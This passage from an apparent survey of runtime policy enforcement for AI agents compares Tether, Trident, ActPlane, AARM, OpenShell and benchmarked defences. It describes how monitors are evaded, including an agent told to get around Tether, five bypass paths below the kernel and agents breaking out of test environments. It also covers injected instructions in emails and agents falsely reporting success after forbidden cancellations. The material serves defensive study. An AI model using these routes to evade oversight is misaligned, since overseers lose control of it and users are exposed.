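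Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, solve this by giving each file a label that follows its contents. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. In their main example, a company wants to keep its server inventory private but lets the agent upload status reports:

| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| upload the report | Public | allow |
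| copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | allow |
| upload the report | Sensitive | deny |

The first and last commands are identical, so no rule that considers each command separately could allow one and deny the other.

Tether's state has three parts: a label σ(*r*) for each file *r*, a label *T* for everything the agent has read so far, and the agent's privilege level. Write *a* ⊔ *b* for the stricter of two labels. The main updates, slightly simplified, are:

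- copying file *r* to file *d* sets σ(*d*) to σ(*r*)
- reading file *r* raises *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*r*)
- writing to file *r* raises σ(*r*) to σ(*r*) ⊔ *T*

Copying a file doesn't change *T*, because the model hasn't read the contents, so the agent can copy a sensitive file and still upload unrelated public ones. But if it displays the inventory on screen, *T* becomes Sensitive, and under the fuller version of the policy the agent can then upload files only to approved addresses.

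The monitor also has to determine what a command will do before it takes effect, and a Python script could do almost anything. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, watches its calls to the operating system and holds its network requests at a proxy. If the policy allows the observed actions, Tether saves the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. When a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't.

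Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a judge model reviews commands. They replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless sessions blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

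These results are impressive but somewhat overstate how well Tether works. The comparison includes only sessions in which Tether could model every action, so it leaves out background processes and database queries. Tether can block both outright, but this makes the agent less useful. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by trying it on sessions from the benchmarks. They estimate that 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious.

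A false-alarm rate of 4.7% may also be too high in practice. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack, Tether would block about 470 harmless sessions for every attack. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which some users would want to know about anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files along with everything else.

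Unlike Dogwood, Tether still allows proofs about its policies. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy for sequences of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. The proofs assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command did, which early versions didn't always do. An agent told to get around the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts at first. It never succeeded after two rounds of fixes for gaps such as a second name for the same file.

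### Tracking data through the model: CaMeL and Trident

Once a model has read a text, anything it does next might depend on that text. A single label for the model's whole context is safe, but it can only get stricter, a problem researchers call label creep, and after a few steps the agent may be unable to do anything useful.

In CaMeL, a 2025 design described in *Trident*, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program before it sees any other data. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. A policy then blocks calls that depend on untrusted data in ways the policy doesn't allow. Because the program is written first, an email can supply values to it but can't add a step.

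The drawback is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. In *Trident*'s main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. The agent has to read the email to find out what to do, but an attacker may have added a line saying the caterer's bank details have changed.

*Trident* uses three models. The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text. A data model, which can't call tools, reads that text instead. The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the administrator's root policy and the tool definitions, before any model reads the untrusted text. A monitor written in ordinary code checks everything the models produce.

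The planner can ask the data model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and the monitor keeps count of how much information comes back. Whether the email contains an invoice is a yes-or-no question, which costs 1 bit. Which of three known suppliers sent it costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Together the two questions have 2 × 3 = 6 possible answers, so the email's author can steer the planner in at most six ways through them. More generally, if the budgets for answers and for success-or-failure messages are β and σ bits, an attacker can choose between at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, with the models' random choices and the user's approvals held fixed. (This σ has nothing to do with Tether's labels.)

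Anything longer, such as the invoice amount, reaches the planner only as a sealed reference, which it can put into a payment without reading the contents. The rule for payments requires the account number to come from the company's supplier records, so the changed bank details fail. No trusted record contains the amount, so the rule allows it to come from the email and only limits it to $5,000. A dishonest caterer could still overcharge up to that limit.

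On a new set of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted text, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more tasks than CaMeL or any other defence in the comparison. No attack succeeded when the system could ask the user for approval. In the main runs, however, the researchers set the budgets so high that they never took effect. The results are therefore evidence for separating the models and checking their calls, but they are little evidence of how useful an agent would be on a tight information budget. The researchers also avoided the newest models, which already resist many of these attacks.

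### Schneider's limit

Some rules are beyond any monitor that can only watch a run and halt it. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that this limits Tether too. A rule is a safety property if every violation shows in some finite prefix of the run, meaning that no continuation could put it right. If *P* is the set of runs that obey the rule, then

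*x* ∉ *P* ⇒ *x* has a finite prefix *p* such that no run beginning with *p* is in *P*

A monitor has to decide when to halt an agent based on what has happened so far. If the run could still turn out to obey the rule, halting would interrupt an agent that might have done nothing wrong. If that remains true at every point, halting is never justified, even if the agent never obeys the rule.

Three rules for the shop show the difference:

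| Rule | When does a violation show? | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never exceed the sum paid. | at the request that would exceed it | yes, with a running total |
| The agent never sends out data from the customer list. | at the upload | yes, with labels that follow the data |
| Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it. | never, because the agent could still pay tomorrow | no |

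Adding a deadline to the last rule, such as 14 days, makes violations detectable. But halting the agent still can't enforce the rule, because stopping it on day 13 doesn't get the customer refunded. AWS plans to extend Dogwood with rules about what must eventually happen, according to InfoQ. An engine that can only allow or deny calls could report an overdue refund but couldn't make the agent pay it.

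Other rules concern several runs at once. The shop might require that its emails to a supplier be the same whatever its customers' addresses are. No single run can break this rule, because a violation is a difference between the emails from two runs with different addresses. Tether can instead enforce a stricter rule by blocking every upload that might contain the addresses, though this causes some false alarms.

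### Monitors that can change actions

Most agent runtimes do a little more than Schneider's monitor, because they refuse a single call and let the session continue. A monitor that can also change, delay or add actions can enforce more rules.

The simplest case is changing an argument. The shop's check could reduce a £250 refund to £200 or remove a card number from an email. HKU SPACE AI Hub describes interceptors, which are functions that AgentCore customers can add to the gateway. Customers could use them to make these changes. The harness then has to tell the model what changed, or the agent will email the customer to confirm a £250 refund. The log should contain both versions of the call so that an investigator can tell whether the model or the monitor chose £200.

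Delaying an action helps enforce rules that require actions to occur together. Suppose every refund must come with a confirmation email. When the agent requests the refund, a monitor that can only allow or halt actions must either block a legitimate payment or risk one with no email. A monitor that can delay actions holds the refund until the agent has written the email, then releases both. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the delayed action. If the email has to quote the payment's reference number, the agent can't write it while the refund is on hold, so neither action can proceed.

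A monitor that can add actions could even enforce the 14-day deadline by paying any overdue refund itself. It would need a reliable record of who is owed what. It would also have to reuse the idempotency key of any refund the agent had already started, or the customer might get £60 from both the monitor and the agent.

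## Where should the policy check sit?

A policy check can stop only the actions that pass through it. A check that limits refunds by amount has to sit where it can read the amount, usually in the harness or in front of the payment service. But if the agent can run its own scripts, those scripts can bypass both, and often only the operating system can stop them. No single position covers every route and also gives the check enough information to tell what the agent is doing.

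### Four positions

A gateway between the harness and the tool servers can inspect the name and arguments of every tool call it forwards. Tools on the agent's own machine and connections that the agent's code opens itself bypass the gateway unless someone routes them through it. The gateway also lacks the customer's original message unless the harness passes it on. An agent can't switch off a gateway on another machine, but it can bypass the gateway if a network administrator leaves open another route to the payment service.

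A permission check in the harness covers the harness's calls to local and remote tools, and it can take the conversation into account. But like a recorder in the harness, it can't track what a script does once the script starts. Anyone who controls the harness's settings can turn the check off, including the agent if its code can edit the settings file.

A developer can also load a policy library into the agent's own process, where it wraps the functions that carry out tool calls. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) rates this position highest for context, because the library can read the user's request, the agent's memory and any reasoning the framework exposes. But the library misses any function the developer forgot to wrap, and other code in the same process may be able to call a tool directly or alter the library. NVIDIA calls this the critical failure: "guardrails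 living inside the same process they're supposed to be guarding". Many harnesses run tools inside the harness process, so a check there can have the same weakness.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a check there also covers scripts and the programs they start. The agent would have to break into the kernel to switch off the check, though an administrator could unload it. A kernel check works only on machines the organization controls, and it picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

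### The semantic gap

The same £600 request looks very different from each position:

| Position | What the check can read |
|---|---|
| gateway | `issue_refund`, order 4417, £600 and the message's headers |
| harness | the same call, plus the customer's message and the conversation so far |
| agent's own process | at least the values 4417 and £600, and more if the library has access to the conversation |
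| kernel | a program opened a connection to the payment service's address |

The semantic gap is the difference between what the kernel observes and what the action means. Encryption widens it because the kernel normally handles the request only after the program has encrypted it. Even if the check could decrypt the request, it would still need the amount the customer paid and a way to identify which of the machine's many connections belonged to this conversation.

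The harness has the opposite problem. It receives the command `python tidy_up.py` but can't determine from it that the script will delete last year's invoices. The kernel detects each deletion as it happens.

### What guardscope found

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked out how much each position covers. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a command, or a connection that a script opens. They sorted existing products into eight designs and derived what happens on each path under each design. An action is checked if it crosses an enforcement point. It is prevented if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network that refuses all unlisted connections. Otherwise, it bypasses the design. For some combinations of path and design, the outcome depends on the company's setup.

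These are the counts for all eight designs:

| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| the same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| the same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
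| harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths escape every design below the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool carries out from inside the harness's process
- requests to another program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- programs that keep running after their tool call has ended
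- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

A check in the kernel always covers four of these paths. It covers scheduled jobs only if the job later does something the check monitors. The only path it always misses is a tool that works purely in memory, which the harness can check.

The number of paths doesn't measure risk. If the shop's agent has only its three remote tools and can't run code, a gateway may cover nearly everything it does. Adding a command line creates many more paths. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete.

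To test the derivation, Toyoda and colleagues fed 15 actions to a real harness under each design, without a model so that the actions would always be the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the log of the control under test. If the control logged a denial but the sensor recorded the action, the denial had failed. Before each run, the control had to refuse a test action, because a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing anything would have produced misleading results.

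The measurements matched the derivation for the kinds of action tested. However, the 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 were derived but not measured. Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or opened network connections directly. Harness permissions combined with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

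The kernel tool, ActPlane, checked seven of the eight other actions and stopped one of them, but it checked none of the seven tool calls. A kernel check can cover an action only if it has a hook, or monitoring point, for that action, and ActPlane as deployed had none that covered the tool calls. It missed the eighth action because of a documented gap in its network hooks. The 13 paths are therefore an upper limit for a kernel check, and a buyer should ask how many of them a particular product covers. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

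All these figures measure coverage, not judgement. A gateway that approves every refund still counts as having checked it.

### ActPlane: the agent writes the rule, the kernel enforces it

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tackle the semantic gap by having an agent translate people's instructions into rules the kernel can apply. They studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. A kernel check could enforce about 45% of these, because they concern commands, files or connections. The rest concern the contents of files or how the agent reasons and communicates.

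Few of these rules can be enforced as written. "Run the tests before committing," for example, doesn't specify the test command. Of the rules that concern something observable in the system, including file contents, only 26% included everything a check would need. An agent that has read the project can fill in the missing details. When Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to translate all 607 enforceable rules into ActPlane's language, every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The translation cost about three cents per rule.

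For a Go project, the rule about tests is roughly to kill any attempt to commit unless `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go file. ActPlane tracks earlier events by labeling programs, files and connections, much as Tether labels files. A rule can block an action, kill the program responsible or just notify the agent. Each rule also includes a reason in plain words, such as an instruction to run the tests first, whereas an ordinary sandbox returns only an error code.

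An agent that writes its own rules might write weak ones, especially if an attacker has misled it. ActPlane therefore loads the operator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and any agents it starts, but can't remove or loosen the operator's rules. Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for the operator's rules. The agent's own rules are meant to help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes.

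The evaluation of ActPlane covered 38 rules, with five recorded sessions for each. Two of the sessions obeyed the rule, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a file that looked harmless. After each session was replayed, the agent continued for up to five steps, and a judge model decided whether it had ended up complying. The outcome was correct if the agent corrected a violation or finished a compliant session without wrongful interference.

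| Check | Correct outcomes, out of 190 | Violations corrected, out of 114 | Compliant sessions disrupted, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| model that judges each tool call | 92 (48.4%) | 44 | 28 |
| text patterns applied to tool calls | 86 (45.3%) | 38 | 28 |
| data tracking at the tool-call level | 93 (48.9%) | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 102 (53.7%) | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 144 (75.8%) | 86 | 18 |

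Giving reasons for denials made more difference than where the check sat. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of violations whether or not it gave reasons. But agents went on to comply after 97.7% of detections when they received a reason, compared with 31.4% when they received only a denial. The full version also disrupted many more compliant sessions, mostly because the translated rules were too broad.

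The comparison favours ActPlane because a kernel can enforce every rule included, and two-thirds of the violations were indirect. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, but the three that check tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files.

A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead agents into unsafe actions. A model wrote rules for each task from the task's description alone, and ActPlane loaded them before the agent started. Without enforcement, 106 tasks ended unsafely. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

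In the 28 cases ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or inside a separate service such as a database. A refund also happens inside a separate service, so the shop couldn't replace its refund check with ActPlane. Adding ActPlane would cause little slowdown. With 32 rules loaded, it slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel, which puts much more load on the system, by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%.

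### AARM: the check must know the context

Errico's AARM is a specification that others can implement. A conforming system must intercept each action before it takes effect and evaluate it against the policy. To address the semantic gap, the system must also track what the agent has read and done so far and use this history in the evaluation.

For example, a policy might allow an agent to email business partners, but the system should deny the email if the agent has just read customers' personal data and the user asked only for an internal sales summary. Context can also support an action that a policy normally forbids. If the user had asked the agent to clear out their own test data, the system could allow it to delete those records, or ask a person. When the evidence is unclear, the system can defer the action until more information arrives.

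A kernel check can't make these distinctions because it has no access to the user's request. Errico therefore says that vendors must not claim conformance based on kernel monitoring alone. A kernel check can still serve as a backstop that blocks access to protected files and known malicious addresses regardless of context.

AARM rates the positions in opposite orders for context and for resistance to bypass:

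| Position | Resistance to bypass | Access to context |
|---|---|---|
| kernel | very high | none |
| gateway | high | limited |
| library in the agent's process | medium | full |

These ratings are based on argument rather than tests. They also fit poorly with AARM's threat model, in which the agent's framework is untrusted, because a policy library alone can conform to AARM even though it runs inside that framework. A gateway seems safer as the main check for an agent that reads messages from strangers. Errico recommends giving the gateway the user's original request at the start of the session, which recovers some of the missing context.

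None of this helps a company whose agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, because the company doesn't control the network, the code or the machine. AARM calls for such vendors to consult the customer's policy service before each tool call takes effect and to wait for its answer. The customer must be able to have a missing answer treated as a denial. The customer still has to trust the vendor to do this for every action.

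### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell is an open-source runtime that combines several of these positions. It runs existing agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in a sandbox without changes to their code. Policy enforcement happens outside the agent's process, and the agent can do only what the policy permits. NVIDIA divides the limits into four groups:

| Limit on | What it controls | Can it change while the agent runs? |
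|---|---|---|
| files | which folders the agent can read or write | no |
| processes | the agent's privileges and which requests it can make to the kernel | no |
| network | which programs can contact which servers, and for what | yes |
| model calls | which model provider receives the agent's prompts | yes |

The kernel enforces the first two limits using security features already in Linux. Network requests go through a component called the supervisor, which can inspect some of them in more detail. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service while blocking writes to it. The supervisor also keeps real credentials away from the agent and adds them only to requests it allows, as Anthropic's Managed Agents does for MCP tools.

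With rules like these, the shop could let its agent look up payments but not create refunds. It would still need a separate check on refund amounts.

A supervisor can run outside the agent's process but still inside the sandbox. In OpenShell's documentation from June 2026, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a child process with fewer privileges, so the separation depended on the agent never gaining the supervisor's privileges. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described the supervisor as running completely separately from the sandbox, which is stronger if every installation follows it.

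Agents often need access that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can ask for it:

1. OpenShell denies a network request. For web requests it can inspect, it tells the agent which program, server and operation it refused.
2. The agent drafts a narrow rule that would allow the request and submits it.
3. A developer reviews the rule from outside the sandbox and approves or rejects it.
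4. If the developer approves, the rule takes effect without a restart and the agent can try again. If not, the agent receives the developer's reason and can propose something narrower.

In NVIDIA's example, the agent asks for permission to update files only in one project's documentation folder. The developer is supposed to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation only as background, which is sensible because the explanation might repeat an attacker's argument. The feature is off by default, and it covers only network rules, so an agent can't use it to request access to more files. Connections to a company's internal addresses stay blocked until a developer lists those addresses separately.

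Approval protects the shop only if the developer reads the proposals, and Errico warns that people who face a constant stream of requests start approving them without much thought. OpenShell includes a policy prover that can help. It uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits set by the operator and, if it doesn't, gives an example of an action that would exceed them.

OpenShell began as an early preview and is now moving out of NVIDIA's sole control. In November 2026, Barkley (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA was donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation accepted it at its "Sandbox" level, for early-stage projects. On 1 December, Delgado (2026) said in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*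 that OpenShell was coming to agents from Perplexity and ServiceNow. In a Chinese news report, *英伟达推出OpenShell，并免费开放给行业*, 杨 (2026) writes that Anthropic is among hundreds of organisations adopting OpenShell, and that NVIDIA and Anthropic have shown it working with a self-hosted version of Managed Agents.

OpenShell is also one half of the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that NVIDIA (2026) published in September after agents at several AI labs broke out of their test environments. The other half, Sentry, monitors agents from a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's largest systems, this processor sits on the server's only path to the model. An agent that took over the server's main operating system, and with it any kernel check, would still have to get past Sentry. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a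 violation.

Sentry needs NVIDIA hardware, whereas OpenShell can run on an ordinary computer. The descriptions of both products also come from their vendor. A test like guardscope's would show how many paths the combination checks.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions, 80 through tool calls and 20 through its own scripts. The shop has a gateway that misses one harmful tool call in ten, so 8 tool calls and all 20 script actions get through, 28 in total. The shop could add one of two further checks, each of which also misses one action in ten:

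| Second check | Harmful tool calls missed | Harmful script actions missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| another check on tool calls, with independent errors | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| a kernel check on scripts | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Another check on tool calls is still useful because it may catch a refund that the gateway wrongly approved. But even a very good one would not check the scripts. The real difference is probably larger than the table shows, because an attacker who found the scripts unchecked would stop using tool calls.

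The guardscope measurements show the same pattern. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. If these results can be added, all three together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The gateway added no new paths because the harness already covered the calls that went through the gateway.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining designs below the kernel adds information but not coverage. Their matrix suggests that this is slightly too strong. Harness permissions alone leave nine paths open. If the shop also blocked direct network access and put all its tool servers behind the gateway, one of the nine would be blocked, three would depend on the setup, and five would certainly stay open. Those five are the paths that escape every design below the kernel, so the conclusion holds for them.

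Covering a path is also not enough if the check there can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. A kernel check could detect a script connecting to the payment service, but not whether the script was about to refund £60 or £600. The shop can instead have the kernel or the network block every connection to the payment service except the gateway's, and keep the payment credentials where only the gateway can use them. Every refund then has to pass the gateway's check, which can compare the amount with the order.

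## How well does enforcement work, and what does it cost?

The value of a policy check depends on how many harmful actions it stops, how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, and how much delay or human effort it adds. The share of attacks stopped means little without the task completion rate, because a check that refused every call would stop every attack. In tests, good checks stop nearly all attacks, but the share of legitimate tasks they keep the agent from finishing ranges from almost none to most.

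Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks, often with an attack planted in every run. The main production data comes from Anthropic and covers its coding agent, Claude Code.

The alternative with the least overhead is to put the rules in the prompt, but it works badly. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents with prompt instructions alone leaked data in all five attack trials. Across 15 trials of a drug-safety system, such agents also accessed US drug regulator data 40 times without authorisation under the policy.

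### AgentSpec and Progent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a money transfer. The check is a condition, such as the recipient not being a verified family member. As enforcement, the software then stops the agent, asks the user, runs a fixed corrective action or has the model reconsider.

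In its main reported result, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

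In a test with a simulated household robot, the unprotected agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in some categories. With AgentSpec it carried out none of them, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios, using rules that earlier researchers had written for those scenarios. Evaluating a rule took under three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

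*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that the right permissions depend on the task. An agent summarising emails has no need to send any. In Progent, a model writes a policy for each task, listing the permitted tools and arguments, and revises it as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each revision with the previous policy. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval.

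Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so a revision adds those tools. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. If this instruction leads the model to permit outgoing email, the solver still detects the new permission, and the approver can refuse it.

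Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. These tests approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy revisions needed approval.

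### ActGov and a harder benchmark

In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared Progent with their own system on newer models. They also used AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring malicious ones.

ActGov fixes its rules before the agent starts work. A model drafts them from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past failures. A solver searches for cases where the draft breaks a stated safety requirement, and administrators review the result. During a session, ActGov reduces each proposed call to a short record with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted message. A model fills in some of these values, but the decision follows from the rules. If the model mislabels where an argument came from, the decision can still be wrong.

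These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro. Task completion is for runs without an attack:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

The retest confirms that Progent stops attacks, but Progent also blocked most of the agent's work on AgentDyn. CaMeL, which plans everything in advance, completed no AgentDyn tasks. ActGov did much better on AgentDyn, though its designers ran the comparison. On AgentDojo, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov with this model.

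ActGov's rules also transferred badly to new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues developed the rules on AgentDojo and applied them to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A company that gives its agent new tools will probably need to revise its rules before the agent is useful again.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker targets one task in 1,000. Going by the AgentDyn figures, for every 1,000 tasks ActGov would prevent about 0.08 successful attacks and leave about 167 more tasks unfinished, or roughly 2,100 more unfinished tasks for each attack prevented. That may be worthwhile if the attack would empty a bank account, but not if it would only send a nuisance email.

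The undefended models in the table also resisted most attacks, whereas in Progent's original tests, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against undefended GPT-4o. As models get better at resisting attacks, a check has fewer successful attacks to prevent, but its false denials do as much harm as before.

### Checks that raise task success

Denying an action can also keep a task from failing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an agent that handles customer service for a simulated airline. The airline's cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even if company policy forbids it. When the agent cancels a booking against policy, the tool reports success, the database is left wrong, and the agent may tell the customer that everything is done. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent errors of this kind.

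The researchers added four gates, which are short functions that run before a tool changes any data. Each gate reads the current database, compares the proposed change with one rule without calling a model, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. One gate checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, another checks baggage charges, a third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it.

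With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 attempts (42.0%), compared with 74 (29.6%) without them. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 attempts per condition found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

The improvement came mostly from tasks where a gate refused something:

| Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
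|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks with at least one refusal | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| 24 tasks with no refusals | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. The first row accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 percentage points gained overall (26/50 × 19.2).

Gates help most when a customer misleads the agent, as in the kettle case. In one task, the customer gives false information to try to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The cancellation gate checks the booking itself, so the customer's false information doesn't affect its decision.

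The gates helped little where the tools already enforced the rules. In a simulated shop whose tools reject forbidden changes, the success rate was 62.5% without the gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate block corrected requests. On another benchmark, a gate that checked whether the requested tool existed blocked no requests in 200 tasks.

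A correct refusal doesn't guarantee success either. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. Some refusals were simply wrong. To find them, the researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
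| baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| basic economy (not in the main tests) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was fast and predictable, but almost always wrong. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal made the agent less successful. A company should audit each rule separately, because a bad rule can go unnoticed when overall results are good.

Better models may still need gates. In 43 of 250 runs, GPT-5.2 attempted changes that the gates refused, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain because nobody has repeated it, and the gates made the model worse at three tasks.

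The study has other limits. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks. They didn't test whether a stronger reminder in the prompt would have worked as well, and they can't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of telling the agent why. Still, the cancellation gate made 161 correct refusals, which is strong evidence that a simple rule can prevent a common and costly mistake.

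### Giving a blocked agent another route

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, tried to make denials less damaging. Their system labels data by who may read it and how trustworthy it is, so it has to deal with label creep. To prevent an agent from getting stuck, APPA answers a denied call with a list of approved ways forward:

- complete a missing earlier step
- get permission for this exact call, once, from a person or program with authority to give it
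- pass the data through an approved tool that removes secrets
- read the untrusted data in a temporary copy of the session

The last option works a little like *Trident*'s separate data model. Suppose the shop's agent has to read a complaint on a public website. It starts a temporary copy of itself, which reads the page and can return only a form with fixed fields, such as an order number and one of four fault types. The system then discards the copy, so malicious instructions on the page never reach the main session. The copy could still return a false order number, so the shop has to decide whether to trust the form's contents.

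APPA was tested with three models on two benchmarks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks on the first benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and 87% to 91% on the second, Bench-Corp, which covers longer office workflows. On Bench-Corp, similar agents without enforcement completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.

Most of APPA's usefulness came from its list of remedies. Without this list, one model's task completion on Bench-Corp fell to 35%. Removing only the temporary copies reduced it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case, so a test of security alone would have rated all three versions equally.

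No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, but this is limited evidence because the runs repeat only 44 task designs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 3/1,320, or 0.23%. If each design counts as one trial, the limit is about 7%. APPA also depends on someone writing correct descriptions of what each tool reads and changes.

### Permitted calls that do harm

A policy that lists permitted tools can't stop an agent from misusing one of them. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of policy tests in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a check has to examine the arguments, the data involved and the context. Even that may not protect the shop from fraud, because a £60 refund for a kettle falsely reported as broken can still have the right tool, order and amount.

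Progent's remaining failures on ASB were similar. The attackers' tools had names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Progent checks only tool calls, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, so it can't stop an attacker from making the agent give the user false information.

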